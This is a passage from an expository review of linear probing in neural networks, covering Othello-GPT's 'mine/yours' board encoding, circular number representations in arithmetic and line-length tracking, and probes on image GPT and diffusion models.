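| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe does slightly better than the nonlinear probe did with the old ones. Point 0 is supposed to be the start of the stream, before any layer has run, but that can't be right for the last column, because the vector at the start holds only the latest move and its position in the list. The column is probably shifted by one layer, which doesn't affect this comparison.

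If we know whose turn it is and whether a disc belongs to that player, we know the disc's colour. Let $c = +1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t = +1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. Ownership is then $o = c\,t$, which is $+1$ for a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine") and $-1$ for an opponent's disc ("yours"). Suppose a layer stores the ownership of one square along a direction $v$, so that the relevant part of the activation is $o\,v$.

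| Player to move | Disc | Ownership | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | $+v$ |
| Black | White | Yours | $-v$ |
| White | Black | Yours | $-v$ |
| White | White | Mine | $+v$ |

A linear probe for ownership only has to check the sign along $v$. For colour, the same direction is useless. A black disc gives $+v$ on black's turns and $-v$ on white's, so over equally many turns of each its average is zero. The average for a white disc is zero too. In symbols, the correlation between colour and the stored number is

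$$\mathbb{E}[c\,o] = \mathbb{E}[t\,o^2] = \mathbb{E}[t] = 0.$$

Colour is the product $o\,t$, so even if the layer also stores $t$, a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, as in the earlier "same sign" example. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is probably how the nonlinear probes succeeded. A linear probe for colour should succeed if trained only on black's turns, because "black" and "mine" would then be the same label.

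The example also accounts for the linear colour probes' score of about 75%. The probes apparently learned little more than which squares were empty. In Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76%. Empty squares are easy to recognise, since a square stays occupied once a player has used it. Nanda and colleagues' probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention step.

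Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached a similar conclusion by testing how well the board can be predicted without working out any captures. Garg trained classifiers on a record of which player had filled each square and how long ago, with all changes of colour left out. These classifiers predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on the model's activations. When the labels were mine, yours or empty, the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The mine/yours probe therefore reads something that the model has computed about captures, while the black/white probe's accuracy on the same activations gives no evidence of such a computation.

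### Editing the board by adding a vector

The ownership directions also make editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, $w$, to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They used the same error count as Li and colleagues.

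| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods work, even though one relies on colour labels. This makes sense because the player to move is fixed in any single position, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the model uses the board, but not that the researcher's labels match how the model stores it.

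A successful edit also doesn't identify the exact direction. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on a mixture of Othello and variants with different rules. Probes trained on ordinary boards could be used to edit the boards of a variant nearly as well as the variant's own probes, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. These edits, like Nanda and colleagues', changed every layer, which makes them strong and perhaps stronger than necessary.

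### Wrong labels or missing information

Othello-GPT is a clear example of the second premise, that the labels come from the researcher. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for colour could have concluded that the model barely tracks the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". The rule for a legal move is the same for both players and depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Ownership is therefore more useful than colour for the model's task, although black and white are the obvious labels for a person looking at the board.

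There are also good reasons to read the episode as a success for linear probes. The board was linearly decodable to within half a percentage point of perfect accuracy. The model uses the information the probe finds, which isn't true of the phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. There is also some evidence for ownership that doesn't depend on square labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also found a linear direction for whether the latest move had captured a given disc. Subtracting that direction cut the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

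The two readings are compatible because a linear probe can work very well once its labels fit the task, but its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing until someone has tried other labels. In Othello, there were few sensible alternatives, and nonlinear probes had already shown that the information was there. Researchers who study language models have no complete set of rules to take their labels from. If a linear probe fails, they can quickly try a nonlinear one before concluding that the information is missing, although the nonlinear probe may do some of the computation itself.

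### Why a transformer might store features linearly

Saurez and colleagues argue that models normally store information linearly because attention and the unembedding matrix, as described earlier, read it linearly. Their argument also assumes that the model applies the same weights at every position. If linear storage is the normal case, researchers can concentrate on finding the right labels.

Suppose one of these linear readers recovers a feature, such as "this text is about France", in many contexts. For a context $c$ with activation $h(c)$, its reading is $w \cdot h(c)$. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, the readings must match:

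$$w \cdot \big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0.$$

The two activations can differ in any direction at right angles to $w$, but not along $w$, so the reader finds the feature in the same place in every context.

A second step is meant to explain why models would have such features at all. A language model usually has many more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so the tokens can't all have perpendicular directions of their own. Saurez and colleagues argue that the best solution is to build each token's direction from shared ones,

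$$w_{\text{token}} = \sum_f \alpha_f\, d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of a feature, such as "mammal", that many tokens have in common. For this to be cheap, each context must involve only a few of the features.

Othello-GPT stores the ownership of each square linearly, even though its 512 dimensions leave room for each of its 60 tokens to have its own perpendicular direction. Nanda and colleagues suggest this is because each neuron in a feed-forward network starts with a matrix multiplication, so it can easily pick out its own combination of linear features. For example, a neuron that checks whether a move is legal needs to combine the ownership of several squares in a line.

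Li and colleagues also couldn't have used the theorem to choose their labels. It covers only properties that a linear map can recover. These include ownership but not colour, and they would have had to train the probes to find that out. Saurez and colleagues add that the argument may not apply to features that work through nonlinear steps, such as attention's choice of which positions to read from. So the theory gives a reason to expect linear features in a transformer, but not to expect that any particular label will match one.

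### What separate probes leave out

A full set of ownership probes has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions are not independent. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_k$ for each of the three states, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B$. The score for square $s$ being in state $k$ is

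$$\ell_{s,k} = r_s^\top B\, f_k.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% of the parameters of the separate linear probes. Lee and colleagues also recovered the separate directions from its parts, and editing the board with it left almost no errors. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. These results don't contradict the linear probes, but training those probes square by square had hidden their shared structure.

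Probes also don't show how the model works out the board. A person would replay the game and turn over the captured discs after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. The evidence so far suggests it uses many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just filled A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model have to correct it.

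To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues trained a small decision tree for each feed-forward neuron to predict the neuron's activity from the board state, the latest move and the discs that move captured. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees left the model's accuracy high, while deleting those neurons reduced it sharply.

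They also tested individual rules. For a square such as H3, they deleted the neurons that respond when a particular diagonal makes the move legal. Outside the middle of the board, such deletions cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the chosen pattern applied, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the model often has other ways to reach the same answer. About half of the neurons in the layer fit no short rule.

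The model may not need the whole board to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the fully correct board. The pattern was similar when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Yet editing the model's internal representation of the board still worked in this phase. Errors averaged 0.11 with the edit and 1.99 without it. The researchers suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task, some of which don't use the full board.

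This supports the fourth premise, that separate probes don't show how one layer's content becomes the next's. An ownership probe's accuracy rises smoothly with depth and would look much the same if the model used one general procedure. But the probes did help with further research. Singh and colleagues labelled the board squares as mine, yours and empty in the input to their trees, and the trees worked about equally well with the probes' readings as with the true board.

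### Larger models and other games

Othello-GPT has only 25 million parameters, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%.

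Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would align one model's final-layer activations with another's, instead of training probes for each square. After alignment, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, which they regard as stronger evidence for a shared representation of the board than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their predictions on random games were illegal. Two models' activations could also be similar because both track the move number or the squares already filled. The study makes it likely that large models can learn Othello's rules from moves alone, but it doesn't test whether they store who owns each square linearly or use that information.

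The kind of games a model is trained on may matter more than its size. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 140,000 games between human players. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes for colour had an error of at least 9.4%. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Its games also tend to become invalid if researchers replace a small fraction of the moves with other legal ones. The clean results on ownership come from the version trained on random games, where strategy doesn't help predict the next move and the model has to rely on the rules.

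For that version, Cao and colleagues added labels for the rules. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, captured nothing or would have been legal for the other player. They left testing whether changing the directions the probes found changes the model's moves to future work. They also tried a detector that needs no labels and measures how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of only 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing.

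Even ownership may be a finer label than the task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how models trained on Othello behave on new tasks. When a model produced the wrong board, it often had the same legal moves as the true one. The paper suggests that such models tend to recover "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves, and to treat different boards alike if they allow the same moves. This is compatible with the 99% accuracy of the ownership probes, which shows that the details are available in Othello-GPT. But a label for every square could again describe the board as a person sees it, while the model mostly relies on a coarser summary.

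## Numbers stored on curves: arithmetic and line lengths

Othello-GPT stores the ownership of a square linearly, which suits a property with two or three values. Numbers have more structure, since they have an order, differ in distance from one another, are odd or even, and wrap around on a clock or calendar. Several teams have found that models store numbers along circles and other curves, and that the shape can matter for the calculation. A linear probe may read such a number almost perfectly without revealing the shape.

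### Twelve numbers on a circle

Suppose a layer stores the numbers 0 to 11 as evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock:

$$h(n) = (\cos\theta_n,\ \sin\theta_n), \qquad \theta_n = \frac{2\pi n}{12}.$$

The table gives the best possible results for three linear probes on these two coordinates.

| Labels | Best linear result |
|---|---|
| Which of the twelve numbers it is | 12 of 12 correct |
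| Even or odd | 7 of 12 correct |
| The value, from 0 to 11 | 63% of the variance explained |

The first probe can give each number $m$ a row of weights that points at its own place on the circle. The score for $m$ is then $\cos(\theta_n - \theta_m)$, which is highest when $m = n$. The even/odd probe has to divide the circle with a straight line, so each side gets an unbroken run of numbers. Even and odd numbers alternate around the circle, so the best line gets only one more right than always answering "even". The regression fails around the point where 11 meets 0. Its best fit is

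$$\hat{n} = 5.5 - \cos\theta_n - 3.73\,\sin\theta_n,$$

which predicts 4.5 for the number 0 and 6.5 for the number 11, because the two are neighbours.

Depending on the labels, a researcher could conclude that this layer identifies every number, roughly represents its size, or barely represents whether it is even. Nor can the researcher infer the circle from the perfect score in the first row, because the first probe would also have scored 12 of 12 if the layer had given each number its own perpendicular direction. In that case, the even/odd probe would have scored 12 of 12 too.

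The circle is useful for addition because adding $m$ means rotating a point by the angle $\theta_m$, which a linear map can do for any fixed $m$. For example, 8 is at 240°, and adding 6 rotates it by 180° to 420°. This is the same as 60°, the position of 2, so the sum wraps around without an extra step.

### Modular addition in a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a trained network does this kind of sum. Their transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons. Given two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112, it had to predict the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and learned to answer nearly all the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed jump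 called grokking.

The trained network turns each number into angles. For a frequency $k$, the embedding holds the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Call this angle $x$, and let $y = w_k b$ be the angle for the second number. The attention and feed-forward parts then combine the two using the standard rules for adding angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y.$$

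Both rules multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, so a purely linear layer couldn't carry them out. Finally, the output matrix gives each possible answer $c$ a score of about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score more than 99.8% of the maximum. The network uses five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and no wrong answer does well on all of them.

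The evidence for this algorithm comes from the weights and from interventions. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions of the neurons' activity, the loss halved. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from random guessing.

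A linear probe for the answer would succeed on these neurons, because the network reads its answer from them linearly. The probe would get the same score if the network had memorised all the sums. A linear regression for the value of the answer could explain less than 1% of the variance from the ten numbers the network uses, because at all five frequencies the values from 0 to 112 go around the circle many times.

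For modular multiplication, the right labels are less obvious. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers found no simple structure in networks trained on it because they looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order. For a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of one base number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. Relabelling the numbers by exponent shows that the network uses a few clean frequencies, as in addition. This mistake resembles the one with black and white discs in Othello, though these researchers were not using probes.

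### A circle of months that the model doesn't add on

Engels and colleagues had found that large language models represent the months and the days of the week on circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found these circles in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. They also found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating August half a turn around the circle.

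They first located the part of the residual stream at the question's last token that affects the answer. The result appeared there after the feed-forward block of layer 18. They then copied this part of the residual stream from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", at about its normal accuracy for such questions. Copying from the question about August into an unrelated sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, and similar swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", but copying from them produced different numbers. A circle with twelve positions would have stored 3 and 15 at the same point.

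Probes also did not detect the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had finished the sum. At layer 18, they detected circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal arithmetic. Setting 28 of that layer's neurons (about 0.2%) to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%.

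Feucht and colleagues found the relevant part of the stream by searching for an effect on the output, a method that can produce the illusions Makelov and colleagues described. But the neuron deletions are less exposed to that risk, and the swaps worked between tasks, so the evidence that Llama adds months this way is strong. The circle of months is also real, but a researcher who found it with a probe and looked no further would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

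### Tracking the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in prose wrapped at widths of 15 to 150 characters. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. To do this, it needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these directly, only a number for each token.

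Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each number of characters in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That score alone would suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

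The curve helps the model compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$. An attention head computes a score by taking a linear reading at each of two positions and multiplying them. If both numbers lay on a straight line through zero, the score would be proportional to $i \cdot k$. It would simply grow with both numbers, with no peak as the line filled up. If they lie on a circle instead, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\varphi$, and the score becomes

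$$\cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \varphi).$$

This is highest when $k$ exceeds $i$ by a particular amount. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same. The researchers found heads that rotate the curve in this way and attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

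A second reason for the curve is precision. If the model stored 150 counts on a straight line, some of their vectors would have to be very long for neighbouring counts to be easy to distinguish. The curve separates neighbouring counts without such long vectors. The model builds the curve from several attention heads in the first layer, each of which contributes almost a straight line.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. In one sentence, the line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

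The researchers also tested their account by changing the input text instead of editing activations. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the sentence about aluminum diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

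Linear probes failed at first in this study but later became useful. The team began with probing and patching, which "turned out poorly". They didn't know that the count and the line width were separate quantities, and they had started with regressions onto a single dimension. They learned what to look for from features found without labels, using a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. They then trained a linear classifier with 150 classes, one for each count, and passed its weights through the attention heads' matrices to see the rotation. The final decision about whether to break the line was also nearly linear. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary in three dimensions predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

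The study covers one model and leaves some steps unexplained, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the approach in open models and also found features whose responses peak at particular positions in a line and don't follow a simple linear trend. It adds that automatically written descriptions of such features often miss their role in counting.

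### When digits and carries become decodable

There is no agreed algorithm for ordinary addition to compare a large model with, and much of the evidence about how large models add comes from probes. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, at the last token before the answer.

| Label | Layer where accuracy is first close to its best |
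|---|---|
| Form of the sum ($a+b$ with the larger number first, $b+a$, or $a+a$) | 10 to 14 |
| Whether each column produces a carry | 19 |
| Total | 19 |
| Hundreds, tens and units digits of the total | 28 |

Yan interprets this order as a sequence of steps resembling human calculation, from recognising the problem to working out the carries and the total, and then the separate digits. The last two rows are a reason for caution, because the probes for the total chose among ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. These probes were therefore reading the units digit by layer 19, while the probe labelled "units digit" did so only from about layer 28. The totals probes had 4,000 examples in a narrow range, while the digit probes had 1,000 spread over all three-digit totals, so the late appearance of digits could come from the probes' data.

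Another model shows a different order. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. The study trained nonlinear probes, which had hidden layers of their own, on each layer of the model. Probe accuracy for the digits and the column sums stayed near chance until layer 24 of 36, then rose for both together. Carries could be read in earlier layers, though less steadily, and accuracy for them peaked at about the same point as for the digits and sums. The two studies differ in the model, the type of probe and the form of the answer, so neither order can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

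Wen and colleagues also question whether "carry" should be a label with a few fixed values. Suppose the two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11. The amount they pass to the left is

$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51,$$

and the carry is the whole number below it, 1. In the model's final layer, activations with the same column sum lay along a path ordered by $\Phi$. A linear probe for the whole-number carry was 96.8% accurate, which gives no hint of this gradual change. The model's mistakes fit the continuous version. They were most common when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, as they would be if the model estimated $\Phi$ with a little noise and rounded down.

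That pattern of errors is good evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe. Their steering experiment is less convincing. They moved activations in the final layer from the average for one digit and carry towards the average for the next, and the model's answer changed. But the unembedding matrix reads the answer directly from this layer. Moving an activation towards the average for "5" should make "5" more likely, whatever role the carry played in earlier layers.

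### Which claims about addition have causal support

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested how often a decodable quantity meets stricter standards. They studied sums and products of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Each test combined a model, a task, a layer, a way of preparing the activations and a quantity, such as a carry or a digit of the answer. They checked whether the quantity was decodable, whether its values formed a recognisable shape, whether the shape belonged to that quantity, and whether removing it affected the answer.

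Of 1,620 cases, 89% were decodable without special preparation of the activations. Of the 1,330 shapes that could be tested for ownership, only 19% belonged to the quantity in question. The rest seemed to come from related quantities. In $23 \times 17 = 391$, for instance, the final 1 follows from $3 \times 7 = 21$, so a shape for the last digit may be a shape for that product. Removing the shape's directions clearly affected the output in about 42% of cases, whether or not the shape belonged to the quantity. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

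The number 46 probably understates how much of this structure the models use. A shape counted as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it grew stronger once the related quantities were removed. A quantity that the model computes from others can easily fail this test and still affect the answer. None of the 217 shapes for carries and answer digits passed, but this doesn't show that the models ignore carries. Kumar and colleagues also looked only at the last token before the answer. Their results support the narrower conclusion that being able to decode a quantity is weak evidence that it has its own shape or affects the answer.

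Interventions by Feucht and colleagues support the claim that Llama forms the sum around layer 18, and Yan's probes for the total agree well with it. Yan's sequence also includes a step for carries and a later step that separates the digits, but only probes support these, as Yan acknowledges. The model may not need the carry step, because the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found add the numbers separately on circles of different periods. The circle of period 10 gives the units digit and circles with longer periods show which ten the total falls in, with no obvious need to pass a carry between them. A probe could still decode the carry, because the numbers being added determine it.

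*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication represents carries explicitly when its text format includes a space before each digit of the answer. It suggests that large models often show no systematic carrying because their training data did not require them to learn it.

### Whether a curve is a problem for linear probes

Linear probes can detect whether the information on these curves is present, because the curves all lie in a few linear dimensions. The character count takes up about six, and a linear classifier with enough classes finds them. The heads that rotate the curve also read it through linear maps, as Saurez and colleagues would expect. Gurnee and colleagues recovered the curve from the weights of their 150-class probe, so a probe can also show the shape if researchers look beyond its accuracy.

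The reply doesn't address how the model uses the curve. Llama represents months on a circle but does addition on other circles. Even when a network calculates on the circle where a probe finds its numbers, it could use more than one method. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which small transformers used different algorithms on the same circles to solve modular addition. Telling these algorithms apart requires examining the weights or intervening on the network.

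The form of the information can also change while a probe's accuracy stays the same. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed a model as it evaluated logical expressions step by step in writing. They measured how few random dimensions were enough to separate "true" from "false" for each intermediate result. Separation was easiest just before the model wrote the result down and again when a later step required the result. In between, separation was much harder, although linear probes could still read the result accurately. Chun and colleagues interpret the easier separation as the model preparing information for use. Like probe accuracy, their measure describes only the activations, so supporting this interpretation requires interventions.

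## Image generators: class labels, depth maps and the task of removing noise

Probes for grammar, discs and digits were at least close to the model's own task, because all three have some bearing on the next token. Developers train image generators to predict pixels or remove noise, but researchers usually probe them for the kind of object in the picture, which has a less obvious link to the training task. This makes image generators a good test of the third premise, that training optimised the model for a different task from the probe's.

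### A model that predicts pixels

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the architecture of the company's language model GPT-2 on images. They shrank each image to as little as 32×32 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512 and laid the pixels out row by row in one sequence. The model, image GPT, learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it. It was trained without labels, and its design did not encode which pixels were neighbours in two dimensions.

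To probe a layer, the researchers averaged its activations over all positions and trained a linear classifier on the result. In a 48-layer version of image GPT, accuracy on three sets of small images rose until about the middle of the network and then fell, much as it does in language models. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best layer reached 96.3%, compared with 94% for a linear probe on a 152-layer network trained with ImageNet's labels. Using image GPT's last layer instead of its best one lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

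On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the accuracy of the best layer grew with the model and the size of the images.

| Parameters | Image size | Best-layer probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 76 million | 32×32 | 41.9 |
| 455 million | 32×32 | 54.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 32×32 | 60.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 48×48 | 65.2 |
| 6.8 billion | 64×64 | 68.7 |

Joining the activations of five layers in the largest model raised the figure to 72.0%.

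OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a post that accompanied the research, suggests that the model's earlier layers gather context into a summary of the image, which the later layers use to predict the next pixel. The probe curve fits this account, but it would also fit a model that built up class information as a by-product and never used it. The researchers did not change the summary to see whether the predicted pixels changed.

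Probe accuracy rose during training as the model's pixel predictions improved, but larger models had more accurate probes even at the same pixel loss. A second version, which filled in missing pixels as BERT fills in missing words, did much worse on linear probes. But it did very well once the researchers retrained all its weights on the labels, so its poor probe scores didn't mean that it had learned little of use for recognising objects.

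### Choosing a noise level as well as a layer

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which learn from images that their developers have deliberately covered with noise. In a common variant called flow matching, each training example mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives $x_t$, the value of $t$ and usually a text prompt, and learns to predict $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. Older models such as Stable Diffusion predict $\epsilon$ itself. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction,

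$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v,$$

with $\Delta = 0.02$ if there are 50 steps. Every step runs the whole network again, so a layer holds different activations at each noise level. A researcher who wants to probe the model must therefore choose a noise level as well as a layer. In most current systems $x_0$ is a compressed version of the image, and a separate network called an autoencoder does the compressing and turns the finished result back into pixels.

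Probe accuracy depends on both the layer and the noise level. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) found that the accuracy of ImageNet probes in a large diffusion transformer peaked around layer 20 and then dropped, which the paper attributes to the later layers' work on fine detail. Accuracy was generally higher at lower noise levels. But *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported its best probe accuracy at $t \approx 0.7$, where the input is mostly noise. Its models were trained on larger images and mostly at high noise levels, which may explain the difference.

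### Class labels and a generator's progress

Chickering and colleagues at Luma AI built ABRA, a family of six text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, to study scaling. With a fixed computing budget, developers can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. For a given budget, the generative loss was lowest at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio for language models. An image token is one cell of the grid on which the model works, and a 512×512 image has 1,024 of them. A model with a billion parameters should therefore be trained on about 195 million images of this size.

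The researchers also trained ImageNet probes on each model and kept the best accuracy over all layers and noise levels. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, this accuracy followed a smooth scaling law. For a fixed amount of compute, it was highest at far fewer tokens per parameter than the generative loss required. Chickering and colleagues don't give an exact figure, but suppose it were 50. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so going from 200 to 50 tokens per parameter would mean doubling the model and halving the data. A developer who relied on the probe would then train too large a model on too few images. Too little data raised the generative loss sharply, while twice the best amount raised it by less than 0.5%.

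The probe's best ratio increased with the budget, but the generator's did not. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that the two would meet at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations and 6 billion parameters, around five times their largest budget and three times their largest model.

A probe's accuracy on class labels is therefore only a rough measure of a generator's progress. More computing power improves both the probe and the generator, but the model with the best probe isn't the best generator for a given amount of computing power. Chickering and colleagues suggest that recognising objects is easier than drawing them at these scales. A model may learn a dog's outline long before it can produce convincing fur.

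The gap doesn't mean that class labels are irrelevant to the generator, because measures of image quality also disagree with the loss. FID and KID, which compare a set of generated images with real ones, improved most when the data grew faster than the model, whereas CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, improved most when the model grew faster than the data.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that class information can help a generator. Yun, Alçalar and Akçakaya (2025), in *No Alignment Needed for Generation*, attached a linear classifier to an early layer of a diffusion transformer and trained the two together, so that the layer had to make ImageNet classes linearly separable. After 400,000 training steps, FID was 12.7, compared with 18.5 without the classifier (lower is better). The model normally receives the requested class as an input, so the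 researchers hid it in about 90% of the classifier's examples to stop the classifier from copying it. When they hid it in only 10%, FID was 20.6, worse than with no classifier.

So making the layer identify the class from the noisy image helped. FID may exaggerate the benefit, since it compares images using features from a network trained on ImageNet classes. The experiment also changed how the model learned, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary generator uses the class direction that a probe finds in it.

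### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

The strongest case for linear probes on an image generator involves the layout of a scene rather than its class. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on flat images without depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617 after discarding those that were corrupted or otherwise unsuitable. They then labeled the finished images with two other models, using TRACER to mark the most prominent object and MiDaS to estimate the relative distance of every part of the scene.

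The team trained separate probes on 16 attention layers at each of the 15 steps, or 240 probes per label. Each probe applied one linear map at every location of the layer's grid, then enlarged the result to the size of the image. For the foreground object, they measured the overlap between the predicted area $A$ and the labelled area $B$ with the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

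which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error.

| Activations from | Step | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion with random weights (best result) | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

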